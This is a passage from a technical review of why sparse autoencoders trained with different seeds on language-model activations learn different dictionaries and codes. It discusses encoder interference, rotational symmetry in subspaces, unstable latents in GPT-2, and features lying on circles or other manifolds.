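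Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), a standard greedy solver, finds the right code. It picks the atom with the largest inner product with the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder. After every pick, it refits all the chosen values together by least squares. If we allow only positive values, OMP first picks a₁ with the value 0.3. The remainder is (0.17, 0), which points towards a₂, so OMP picks a₂ next. Refitting both values gives 0.4 and 0.2.

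O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-step encoder always has such a gap when there are more features than coordinates and at least two can be active at once. For encoders that pass active values through unchanged, the reason is short. Let G = WA, the encoder matrix times the true dictionary. When features i and j are both active, latent j receives

Gⱼⱼzⱼ + Gⱼᵢzᵢ + bⱼ.

This equals zⱼ for all values of zᵢ and zⱼ only if Gⱼⱼ = 1, Gⱼᵢ = 0 and bⱼ = 0. If every pair of features can occur together, G must be the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But G passes through only n coordinates, so its rank is at most n, which is less than m.

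The theorem does not give the size of the gap. For 4,096 features in 768 coordinates with 40 active, the interference from the other 39 active features, roughly calculated, is at least a fifth of a typical feature value for any encoder matrix. That is enough to put some wrong latents among the top 40.

The encoder's errors also affect the atoms, because training adjusts the dictionary to the codes the encoder can compute. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with 16 features, 3 of them active, in 8 coordinates. When neither the codes nor the dictionary was known, sparse coding with a solver produced codes with an over 10% higher correlation with the true values than the SAE's codes, and atoms about 10% closer to the true ones. An encoder with a hidden layer improved the atoms by about as much, but its codes were only slightly better.

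To check for an encoder gap in a trained SAE, one can keep the dictionary fixed, run OMP on a sample of activations, and compare its error with the encoder's. One can then match the two runs and compare their codes, first from the encoders and then from OMP. If OMP lowers the error and the codes agree much better, the encoders caused much of the disagreement in the codes. OMP is too slow to run on more than a sample. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* reports that it is about 11,000 times slower than the encoder for an ordinary dictionary. For atoms with seven nonzero coordinates each, the same paper finds that a one-shot version of OMP and the encoder chose supports that overlapped by about 82%. Refitting the values lowered the relative error by 0.024, so the gap there was small.

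The encoder may still be the problem even if replacing it with a better solver after training does not improve recovery. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a solver called FISTA on the dictionaries of trained SAEs, recovery hardly improved. With the true dictionary, the same solver maintained a correlation of at least 0.95 with up to 10,000 features. They conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, since no solver can repair atoms that point in the wrong directions. But a weak encoder may have produced those atoms during training, and the only way to find out is to retrain with a better encoder. Finding a dictionary can also be hard without an encoder. With 5,000 features, the atoms found by classical dictionary learning had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true atoms.

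### Agreement on data with a known dictionary

Nelson and colleagues did retrain with a better encoder. In the synthetic test mentioned in the first section, they built each activation from 4,096 random directions in 768 coordinates, drawing a Gaussian value for each direction and keeping the 40 largest in magnitude. The SAEs had 4,096 atoms and k = 40, so both settings matched the data. They then made three changes, one after another:

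- Signed latents. The encoder keeps the 40 values largest in magnitude and lets them be negative.
- A regulariser that pushes atoms likely to be active together towards right angles.
- A five-step encoder, which starts from h = 0 and repeats h ← σ(Sh + W(x − b)) with a learned matrix S.

The first step of the new encoder is the same as the ordinary encoder, and later steps can correct its interference. If W = Bᵀ and S = I − BᵀB, each step adds to the current code the inner products of the atoms with the part of the input that the code does not yet reconstruct. In the two-dimensional example, with negative values set to zero, the code goes from (0.3, 0, 0) to (0.3, 0.15, 0) to (0.375, 0.15, 0), and continues towards (0.4, 0.2, 0).

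The table gives the results for these data and for layer 12 of Pythia-160M. Atom agreement is the PW-MCC, and code overlap is the intersection over union of the active latents.

| Data | SAE | Error | Atom agreement | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic | + signed latents | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
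| Synthetic | + regulariser | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic | + five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia | + signed latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | + regulariser | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia | + five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

A nearly perfect dictionary existed for the synthetic data. The last SAE found essentially the same one with every seed, but plain TopK did not, so disagreement between seeds does not by itself show that activations are ambiguous. The high error of the TopK runs was a warning that training might have failed, since an SAE that leaves 45% of the squared length unexplained is far from any exact sparse dictionary.

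Most of the gain in atom agreement came from the signed latents, so the TopK baseline is less representative than it looks. The synthetic feature values take both signs, so an SAE without negative latents would have needed 8,192 atoms, twice as many as the TopK SAE had, and better optimisation could not have fixed this shortage of atoms.

With signed latents, the remaining fault was in the encoder. The atoms already agreed at 0.935, but the encoders' codes overlapped by only 0.487, while the codes OMP computed from the same dictionaries overlapped by 0.914. For plain TopK, OMP barely improved the overlap because the dictionaries differed. The regulariser made almost no difference on these data.

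Nelson and colleagues also tested a harder dictionary, with directions drawn from clusters. Atom agreement rose from 0.633 with plain TopK to 0.932 with the full set of changes, and the error fell from 0.357 to 0.040.

### When the atoms agree and the codes do not

Two runs can learn exactly the same dictionary and still use it differently if it fails the spark condition. Suppose it contains the four atoms

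(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5,

and k = 2. The activation (3, 3) is 3 times each of the first two, or √5 times each of the last two. Both codes are exact, so a TopK loss does not prefer either, although an L1 penalty would favor the second because its latents sum to 4.5 instead of 6.

Nelson and colleagues generalise this example into an impossibility theorem. For any k of at least 2, there is a dictionary such that, for every continuous encoder, another encoder has the same error bound but activates different latents on some inputs. The theorem does not show that SAEs learn such dictionaries. Unlike a real dictionary, the one they construct has all its atoms in a k-dimensional subspace. But a few nearly dependent atoms could cause the same ambiguity locally, and comparing atoms would not reveal it.

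Restricted isometry excludes this. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Bh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

for every sufficiently sparse code h and some δ below 1, so that no such code nearly cancels out. Checking every possible support is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the inequality only for codes on the union of two supports that occur in the data. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property, or aRIP. In the example above, the union of the two supports holds four atoms in a plane, so some combination of them is zero and aRIP fails.

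One estimate of how well a dictionary satisfies aRIP uses the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations for an input. It takes the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between their atoms, which would all be 1 if the atoms were perpendicular. The score is the eigenvalues' mean squared distance from 1, and the regulariser adds the same quantity to the loss. For 80 random atoms in 768 coordinates, the score should be about 0.10, and the SAEs on random directions matched this. TopK SAEs on Pythia had 0.18, and the regulariser reduced the score for signed SAEs from 0.18 to 0.11. Because the score is an average, it can be low even if a few combinations of atoms are bad. Even for random atoms, the extreme eigenvalues are about 0.46 and 1.75, which gives a δ of about 0.75.

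Under their positive theorem, two SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign, if both satisfy aRIP and have low enough error on every input. The supports must also be varied enough that each atom is the only one shared by some pair of supports, which rules out two atoms that always occur together. The argument resembles the classical one, except that the subspaces of matching supports are close rather than equal. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues were formalising the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, when they found that one assumption was too weak. The proof needs the values on each support to vary enough even among inputs that also share a support in the other run, which the revised assumption ensures.

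The theorem is a poor test for a trained SAE because its bound applies only when the error is very small. With k = 40 and activations of length 1, the squared error must be below about 0.00004 on every input, even if the atoms on each pair of supports are perpendicular. The best synthetic SAE averaged 0.001 and the best Pythia SAE 0.148. The theorem is still useful for choosing what to measure. On Pythia, the regulariser raised the overlap of OMP's codes from 0.398 to 0.472 while atom agreement fell slightly, which suggests that nearly dependent atoms caused some of the disagreement in OMP's codes. However, the overlap of the encoders' own codes fell from 0.631 to 0.526.

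### Two readings of the Pythia result

The five-step encoder did not increase atom agreement on real activations. Compared with plain TopK, the full set of changes lowered the error on Pythia from 0.166 to 0.148, but also lowered atom agreement from 0.813 to 0.797. On DINOv2, the error fell from 0.217 to 0.191 and agreement fell from 0.836 to 0.807. Signed latents alone had raised agreement on both models, so the drop came with the five-step encoder.

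Nelson and colleagues infer that optimisation is the main remaining barrier to agreement between runs. The low error shows that the new encoder can represent good codes, so they think a lack of expressiveness cannot explain why the runs disagree. They add that the SAEs may be too small for the activations. Paulo and Belrose likewise blamed local optima for the disagreement they measured.

Another explanation is that Pythia's activations have no unique sparse dictionary of this size. A more flexible encoder would then lower the error by fitting structure that several dictionaries can describe equally well, and different seeds would produce different dictionaries. The result fits this explanation at least as well. Ruling out the encoder's expressiveness as the cause of disagreement between seeds leaves both optimisation and ambiguity as possible causes, and the fall in error does not distinguish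 between them.

The amount of training gives some reason to doubt that the Pythia runs were too short. The synthetic SAEs reached 0.999 after about 82 million activations, while the Pythia SAEs were trained on 512 million and reached only 0.797. But the synthetic features were all equally common, unlike real ones, so many of Pythia's features may have had far fewer updates. OMP's codes also overlapped less than the encoders' codes in every Pythia run. Nelson and colleagues take this as a sign that training on real activations is more complicated. It could equally mean that OMP, which fits each activation separately, selects almost arbitrarily among similar atoms when no sparse code fits well.

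These explanations predict different results for further experiments. If optimisation is the problem, some runs should end at higher losses than others, or a transplant should reach a lower loss than every original run. Longer training and better optimisers should then both lower the loss and raise agreement between runs. If the activations are ambiguous, the losses should match to within sampling error, and the runs should still disagree after the loss has settled, with agreement no longer rising. Groups of unmatched atoms may also span the same subspaces in different runs. If the SAEs are too small, a wider dictionary should reduce the error and make the runs agree more.

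One can also test the training recipe on synthetic activations that resemble the real ones more closely. One takes the dictionary of a trained SAE, draws its latents independently while keeping each latent's frequency and spread of values, and trains new seeds on the resulting sums. These activations have a sparse dictionary by construction, with both rare and common features. If the new runs disagree as much as the originals did, the recipe cannot find such a dictionary even when one exists, and the original disagreement is no evidence of ambiguity. If they agree, the recipe can handle rare features, and the original disagreement more likely comes from something the synthetic data lack, such as features that occur together or span more than one dimension.

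## Features that fill a subspace without preferred axes

Some variables, such as the location of a city, take more than one number to specify. If a network encoded location in a plane, there would be no reason for it to use north–south and east–west axes rather than any other pair. If the cities lay evenly in all directions, the activations would form a round cloud in that plane, with no preferred axes for an SAE to find.

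### Rotations that leave the loss unchanged

Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the activation space, and suppose that Rx has the same distribution as x. Take an SAE with dictionary B and encoder f. Now build a second SAE with dictionary RB and encoder f(R⁻¹x), which turns each input back, encodes it, and turns the result forward again. Because R preserves lengths, its error on x is

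‖x − RBf(R⁻¹x)‖² = ‖R⁻¹x − Bf(R⁻¹x)‖².

The right-hand side is the first SAE's error on R⁻¹x. Since R⁻¹x has the same distribution as x, the two SAEs have the same average error. Their codes also have the same distribution, so they have the same average number of active latents and the same average latent sum. The atoms keep their lengths, and an encoder σ(Wx + b) becomes σ(WR⁻¹x + b), which has the same form. The two SAEs therefore have the same average loss under TopK, L1 or any other loss that depends only on the size of the error and on the code, so if one is optimal, the other is too.

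A reflection that only swaps two features reorders the atoms and gives the same dictionary. But a round cloud is unchanged by any rotation in its plane, and only a few of these rotations can map a finite set of atoms onto itself. The rest give different dictionaries with the same loss. An SAE's random initial weights have no preferred direction either, so different seeds should produce dictionaries at different angles.

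Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard linear method for finding a subspace, has a stronger ambiguity that holds for any data. If the columns of W are perpendicular unit vectors and Q is any orthogonal matrix, then W and WQ reconstruct every input identically because WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) shows. However, the latents change from z to Qᵀz, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that mixing a sparse code this way generally destroys its sparsity. Requiring sparsity therefore removes most of PCA's freedom, but not the part that comes from a symmetry of the activations.

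### How matching can hide a rotation

To cover a plane using two axes, an SAE whose latents cannot be negative needs two pairs of opposite atoms: (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and (0, 1) and (0, −1). With k = 2, it reconstructs every point in the plane exactly. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found that in SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B activations, latents active on a large share of tokens tend to form nearly opposite pairs like these.

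If a second run learns the same four atoms turned by 30 degrees, each has a cosine of 0.87 with its nearest counterpart. The cosine is lowest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.707. At a threshold of 0.7, all four atoms therefore count as matched at every angle, and the ambiguity goes undetected. Averaging the cosines does not help much, because their mean over random angles is 0.90.

In r dimensions, any unit vector has a coordinate of magnitude at least 1/√r, so the guaranteed cosine with the nearest of 2r such atoms falls to 1/√r. A random rotation usually gives a higher cosine than this minimum, and the last column of the table shows the calculated chance that an atom then has a match at 0.7.

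| Dimensions | Guaranteed cosine | Chance of a match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 16% |
| 15 | 0.26 | 4% |

A latent that almost never reappears at this threshold is therefore unlikely to be an axis of a round plane. If it is an axis of a round subspace, that subspace must have about 15 or more dimensions.

### When the tie is not exact

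In a model with more features than coordinates, the other features cannot all be perpendicular to the plane. Rotating the plane's contents therefore changes their angles to the other features, which changes the distribution of activations, so the argument no longer applies exactly. But one can still rotate only the dictionary atoms in the plane and keep the others fixed. If the values in the plane have a rotationally symmetric distribution and are independent of the other features, an ideal solver could then reconstruct the activations just as well with the same number of latents. In a one-step encoder, interference depends on the angle, so some angles would work slightly better than others.

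Real clouds are also only roughly round. Suppose the values are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 0.9 along two perpendicular axes. The average sum of the latents is then proportional to 2.00 if they lie along those axes and to 2.01 if they lie at 45 degrees to them. An L1 penalty would favour the first pair of axes by half a percent, which training could easily miss. A TopK loss with k = 2 is the same for both pairs, since latents pointing both ways along any two axes can reconstruct every point in the plane. TopK can thus be ambiguous without any symmetry if the feature fills the plane and the code has room for two latents.

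Many more atoms are necessary when k is smaller than the dimension of the subspace. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that to reconstruct contributions of length t to within ε, the number of atoms must grow at least in proportion to

(t/ε)^((r − k)/k).

For example, reconstructing points in a plane with at most 10% error takes 32 evenly spaced atoms if only one latent can be active, but four atoms reconstruct them exactly if two can be active. Rotating the 32 atoms changes the dictionary very little, because each rotated atom is within 6 degrees of an original one. Features that run along a circle have the same symmetry, and the question is again how many atoms cover them.

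Under an L1 penalty, the best dictionary for a round subspace may not consist of axes. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding a diagonal atom to the axes can lower the loss, for much the same reason that the penalty favoured a merged atom in the first section. The symmetry argument still holds for whichever dictionary is best, because every rotation of that dictionary has the same loss.

### The older result for independent subspaces

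The same ambiguity arises in independent component analysis (ICA), a signal-processing method that separates a mixture into its sources by assuming they are statistically independent rather than sparse. Independent subspace analysis allows sources to depend on each other within a group, but assumes the groups are independent. Theis showed in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* that every random vector with a finite covariance can be split into independent groups that cannot be divided further. This split is unique except for the order of groups of equal size and an invertible change of axes within each group.

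Rotating independent Gaussian sources of equal variance gives independent Gaussians again, so the theorem puts all Gaussian sources in one group and leaves that group's axes undetermined. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) later gave a uniqueness proof that also yields an algorithm. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* notes that if the data are first rescaled to have equal variance in every direction, only rotations and reflections within each group remain undetermined.

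Theis also tested ordinary ICA on such data. He mixed a two-dimensional group with a single source and ran three ICA algorithms 100 times. No run recovered the original directions, but two of the algorithms separated the group from the single source. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* proves that, under certain conditions, one can run ordinary ICA first and then sort the components into groups.

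The equivalent for SAEs is to group each dictionary's atoms and compare the subspaces that the groups span. But these theorems assume that the sources have no more dimensions in total than the data. They therefore don't prove that subspaces can be recovered when axes cannot in a language model with more features than coordinates, though they make it plausible.

### Crowded features

Features with definite directions can also be hard to tell apart when too many of them share a few dimensions. Any r + 1 vectors in an r-dimensional subspace are linearly dependent, so the spark of such a group is at most r + 1. The spark condition therefore fails when more than r/2 of the features can be active together.

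Suppose 20 features lie in a plane at fixed angles, and each has the value 1 when active. If only one is active, the activation's component in the plane is one of 20 points. These points don't form a round cloud, and the true directions are easy to see. If two are active, the codes are ambiguous, as they were for the four atoms in a plane in the previous section, even though the data have no rotational symmetry.

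The difference affects what better methods could achieve. A round cloud has no true axes for any method to find. When features are crowded, inputs where only one feature is active still reveal that feature's direction, so a better objective or encoder might recover it.

### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues ran the largest test of these ideas. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 64 on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each run used the same billion tokens in the same order, so the runs differed only in their initial weights. They found that 9.8% of latents were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and 52.2% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. A separate comparison of layers in the same paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable for this layer and width,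 so the exact shares are uncertain.

The share of unstable latents also varies between models and layers. With 16,384 latents, 21.9% were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, 3.1% at layer 10, and 0.5% at layer 18 of Gemma-2 2B. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the unstable share from 6.2% to 46.8%, while at layer 7 of GPT-2 the same change lowered it from 8.0% to 5.1%.

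Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling. Explanations written by a language model contained "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, and "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 latents as stable or unstable using only the explanations.

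To measure how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents to zero. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Even so, removing the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly. When the reconstruction replaced the activation inside GPT-2, removing them also increased the next-token loss much less than removing the stable ones.

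This is reassuring for anyone who relies on the stable latents, but it does not show what causes the instability. If removing an atom hardly changes the loss, rotating it slightly will hardly change the loss either, whether or not the activations are symmetric.

As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of latents fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share continued to rise slowly. An average unstable latent would fire about 18 million times in 10 billion tokens, so a shortage of updates is unlikely to explain the plateau. The runs could still be stuck at different local optima, or the encoder could be too weak.

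As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, and unstable latents dominated over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although automatic explanations could still score well. SAE training therefore does not produce the agreement seen on the trained network for just any activations. The control does not explain why a tenth of the latents in the trained network fail to recur.

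### How much overlap chance would give

Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the unstable latents often reflect different choices of axes within a shared subspace. Part of their evidence is the effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of atoms really uses. If s₁, s₂, … are the singular values of the matrix of atoms and pᵢ is sᵢ divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−p₁ log p₁ − p₂ log p₂ − …).

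In samples of equal size, the effective rank was 65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable latents and 81% for stable ones. It was 59% for latents that reappeared in at most 1% of runs. For comparison, the calculated effective rank of 768 random directions is about 80% of the dimensions. The directions of unstable latents are therefore more concentrated than those of stable ones, but their effective rank is still about 500.

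The paper then tests whether different runs share those dimensions, using the subspace overlap defined earlier. The r main directions of one run's unstable atoms capture almost as much of another run's unstable atoms as they do of the first run's. But a random subspace of 500 dimensions would capture 65%, and Gerasimov and colleagues give no chance level for GPT-2. If the overlap at r = 500 were 90%, it would be only about 70% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A comparison at r = 50 would be more informative, because chance would be only 6.5%.

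Random directions are also too easy a baseline to beat, because activations do not fill the space evenly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that attention outputs effectively use about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream. Gerasimov and colleagues mention this collapse as a possible cause of the low rank. If unstable atoms mostly describe attention outputs, their spans would overlap between runs even if every atom were an arbitrary direction within the subspace those outputs use. A stricter baseline would draw random atoms with the same covariance as the activations.

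*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* recommends comparing every stability score with its value for random dictionaries. In the paper's short training runs, reconstruction could seem to have converged while the similarity between atoms was still within 1.5% of this random baseline.

Subspace tests are sharper for small groups of latents because less overlap is expected by chance. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares groups of at most eight latents for the same concept in SAEs trained on a protein model. In 384 coordinates, chance overlap for such a group is about 2%. A positive control, which rotated a real group of atoms within its own span, gave an overlap of 1.00. The latents for one concept, a type of motif, had low overlap, so under this grouping their disagreement was not a rotation within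 a shared subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues found better evidence of shared structure in another test on GPT-2. They trained a linear classifier to predict from an atom's direction whether its latent is unstable, then applied it to other runs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.7 and nearly the same on other runs as on the run used for training. Calling every latent unstable would score only about 0.2. Instability is therefore tied to particular regions of activation space, which is evidence against pure noise. But an atom in such a region could be unstable because the region has no preferred axes, because it is crowded, or because the loss there is nearly flat.

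Given the matching threshold, the calculation above implies that the unstable latents could be axes of round subspaces only if each subspace had about 15 dimensions or more. Rotated axes of planes would look stable, and rotated axes of subspaces with three to ten dimensions would mostly fall among the 38% of latents that are neither stable nor unstable.

### A synthetic plane with twenty features

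Gerasimov and colleagues also built synthetic activations to check that a shared subspace can produce unstable latents. The data have 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty have generic directions, and the other 20 lie in one plane. Each activation is the sum of eight randomly chosen features, each with value 1. TopK SAEs found the 80 features in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Still, the spans of those latents overlapped between runs clearly more than a random baseline.

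Rotation within the plane cannot explain a match rate as low as 25%. If each run had 20 atoms at random angles in the plane, more than 99% of them would have a match at the 0.7 threshold. Many of the atoms must therefore point partly or wholly outside the plane. Perhaps a few atoms in each run cover the plane adequately, and the rest fit the remaining error.

The data also determine the 20 directions. About a third of the activations contain exactly one of the 20 features, together with seven of the 80 generic features. If the SAE may use eight latents, as the generating process does, seven go to the generic features and one is left for the plane. Only an atom along the feature's own direction then gives zero error. A dictionary missing any of the 20 directions therefore has a higher error than the lowest possible for a dictionary of this kind. The example shows crowding combined with imperfect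 learning, not structural ambiguity.

However, the TopK loss does little to guide training towards the true atoms. When two or more of the 20 features are active, as they are in half of the activations, two axes can reconstruct their sum as well as the true atoms can. Only the activations with a single feature in the plane favour the true atoms.

Gerasimov and colleagues recovered some of those directions after training. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, then added that latent's contribution back to the SAE's reconstruction error to estimate the single feature active in the plane. They grouped these estimates into one cluster per feature in the plane and used the cluster centres as new atoms, which were much closer to the true directions. This method would not work if the estimates formed a round cloud, because there would be no clusters to find.

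When Gerasimov and colleagues froze the new atoms and retrained the encoder, though, explained variance did not improve. A one-step encoder may be unable to use such atoms. Twenty evenly spaced atoms in a plane are 18 degrees apart, so a feature's inner product with the neighbouring atoms is 95% as large as with its own atom, and those neighbours can push other features out of the top eight. They present the procedure as a diagnostic because it depends on knowing how many features share the plane.

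### The same activations under other objectives

If the symmetry argument is right, a round subspace should be ambiguous under every sparsity objective, because a rotated dictionary scores the same as the original under all of them. The paper's GPT-2 results can test this prediction, and the table shows the results for layer 7. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work for several values of k.

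| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Like the L1 SAE, the JumpReLU SAE is more stable than TopK at similar explained variance. It explains as much variance as TopK with k = 80 but has only a third as many unstable latents. This suggests that most of the instability under TopK comes from the objective rather than from a symmetry of the activations. The unstable share under TopK also rises with k, as one would expect if a larger k lets the SAE use extra latents in many equivalent ways.

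Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, described one case of this freedom in detail. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, a few very large values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. One atom along that direction could reconstruct this part of the activation, but so could two atoms at 60 degrees on either side of it, because their sideways parts cancel. For an activation of length 10, the single atom's latent has the value 10, and the pair's latents have the value 10 each. If k is large enough for both latents in the pair to be active, the TopK loss is the same for either code, and this is also true of pairs at any other angle. An L1 penalty favours the single atom because its total is 10 rather than 20.

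The SAEs did learn between 38 and 106 of these partly aligned atoms per model, and the atoms almost never recurred. Delisle and Tan then added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and kept the other settings fixed. Among the 50 latents whose removal most increased the model's loss, the share with a match in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The dictionaries had been ambiguous even though the direction was well defined, and a small change to the objective removed most of the ambiguity.

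The low recurrence of the most important latents need not contradict the masking experiment, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents at random and this pattern appears only at the very top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. Their partly aligned atoms made up only about 1% of live latents, too few to account for the roughly 10% that were unstable in the 96 runs. Adding the same small penalty to those runs and counting how many latents remain unstable at equal explained variance would test whether the rest have a similar origin.

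## Features that lie along a curve or surface

The round clouds of the previous section fill their subspace, but some features occupy only a curve or a surface within one. A circle, for example, lies in two dimensions, and a single number, the angle, describes a position on it. A feature manifold is a curved, low-dimensional set of activations along which one concept varies. Each atom is a single straight direction, so an SAE has to use several atoms to cover such a shape, and different runs can do this in different ways.

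### Days, years and colours

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known examples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They clustered the atoms of GPT-2 SAEs by cosine similarity, then plotted the activations reconstructed from each cluster. In three clusters, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle.

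The term "reducible" distinguishes bundles of simpler features from features that lie along a curve or surface. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. A round Gaussian cloud is reducible because its coordinates are independent along any pair of perpendicular axes. A circle can't be split this way because one coordinate always limits the other.

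The circles also affect the models' answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. In early layers, replacing only the activation's position on the circle and setting the rest of the activation to its average changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found more shapes at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Ages and temperatures lie along lines, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface.

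It is less clear that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noted that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing in between, although "very late on Monday" moves the activation towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. When an early-layer activation was moved around the ring at constant speed, later layers responded in seven steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, about as far as phrases about the weather did, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move outside the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours.

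For an SAE, seven points are very different from a continuous circle. If each text mentions one day and the SAE uses one latent for it, seven atoms can reconstruct the days perfectly, and the uniqueness theorem for k = 1 fixes their directions. The days of the week, the standard example of a manifold, may therefore cause no ambiguity of this kind. But they are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

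### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues generalise the linear sparse model to an additive mixture of manifolds,

x = p₁ + p₂ + …,

where each p is a point on the manifold of one active feature and only a few features are active. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the linear sparse model again.

Let r be the number of dimensions that a manifold spans, such as 2 for a circle and 3 for a helix. An SAE captures the manifold if a fixed group of at most r atoms reconstructs every point on it to within a small error. The same few latents then describe the concept everywhere, and only their values change. In tiling, each latent fires only on a short stretch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering when the stretches barely overlap. Dilution combines capture and tiling. Several latents fire at each point, the set changes gradually along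 the manifold, and the SAE uses many more than r atoms in total.

The limit of r atoms is too strict for most SAEs. Latents usually cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin needs at least three atoms, or four if the SAE uses two opposite pairs. It seems reasonable to count these cases as capture too.

### A circle with one active latent

Suppose a feature is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can spend one latent on it. Place n atoms of length 1 at equal angles. A TopK encoder whose rows equal the atoms picks the nearest one, at some angle θ from the input, and gives its latent the value cos θ. The squared error is then sin²θ. Each atom serves angles up to a = π/n on either side, so the mean squared error is

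1/2 − sin(2a)/(4a).

Equal spacing minimizes the total error. An arc of half-width a contributes an error proportional to a − ½ sin(2a), which grows faster as the arc widens, so evening out two unequal arcs always lowers the total.

Every rotation of these atoms has the same error, by the symmetry argument in the previous section. Two runs disagree most when their tilings are offset by half a tile.

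| Atoms | Mean squared error | Cosine at half a tile | Overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.71 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 0.92 | 1/3 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 0.99 | 1/3 |

When each latent shares half of its stretch with its partner, the overlap is a third, because the two together cover one and a half stretches. Over random rotations, the overlap averages 0.62. Neither figure depends on the number of atoms.

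If years lay on such a circle, one run might have a latent for 1960 to 1969 and another run a latent for 1965 to 1974. Their atoms would point in almost the same direction, so matching by cosine would pair them. But someone labelling the latents would name them differently, and the two runs would assign 1962 to different latents.

### Why simple manifolds do not produce orphans

At the usual threshold of 0.7, every atom in the table has a match in every rotation. A tiled circle therefore makes the codes disagree even though the atoms appear to agree. By contrast, many of the orphans found in practice fall in the low peak of the two-peaked cosine distribution.

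The same reasoning applies to tilings of any shape in any number of dimensions, provided that a single latent reconstructs each point. An atom b in run B covers a small region of the manifold, so it points close to some point in that region. Run A must also reconstruct that point with a single atom. If the highest cosine between the point and any of run A's atoms is c, a share 1 − c² of the point's squared length is left unexplained. For b to be an orphan at 0.7, that share must exceed 51%, and for a cosine of 0.33 it must be 89%. So if run A reconstructs the manifold even moderately well, b has a match.

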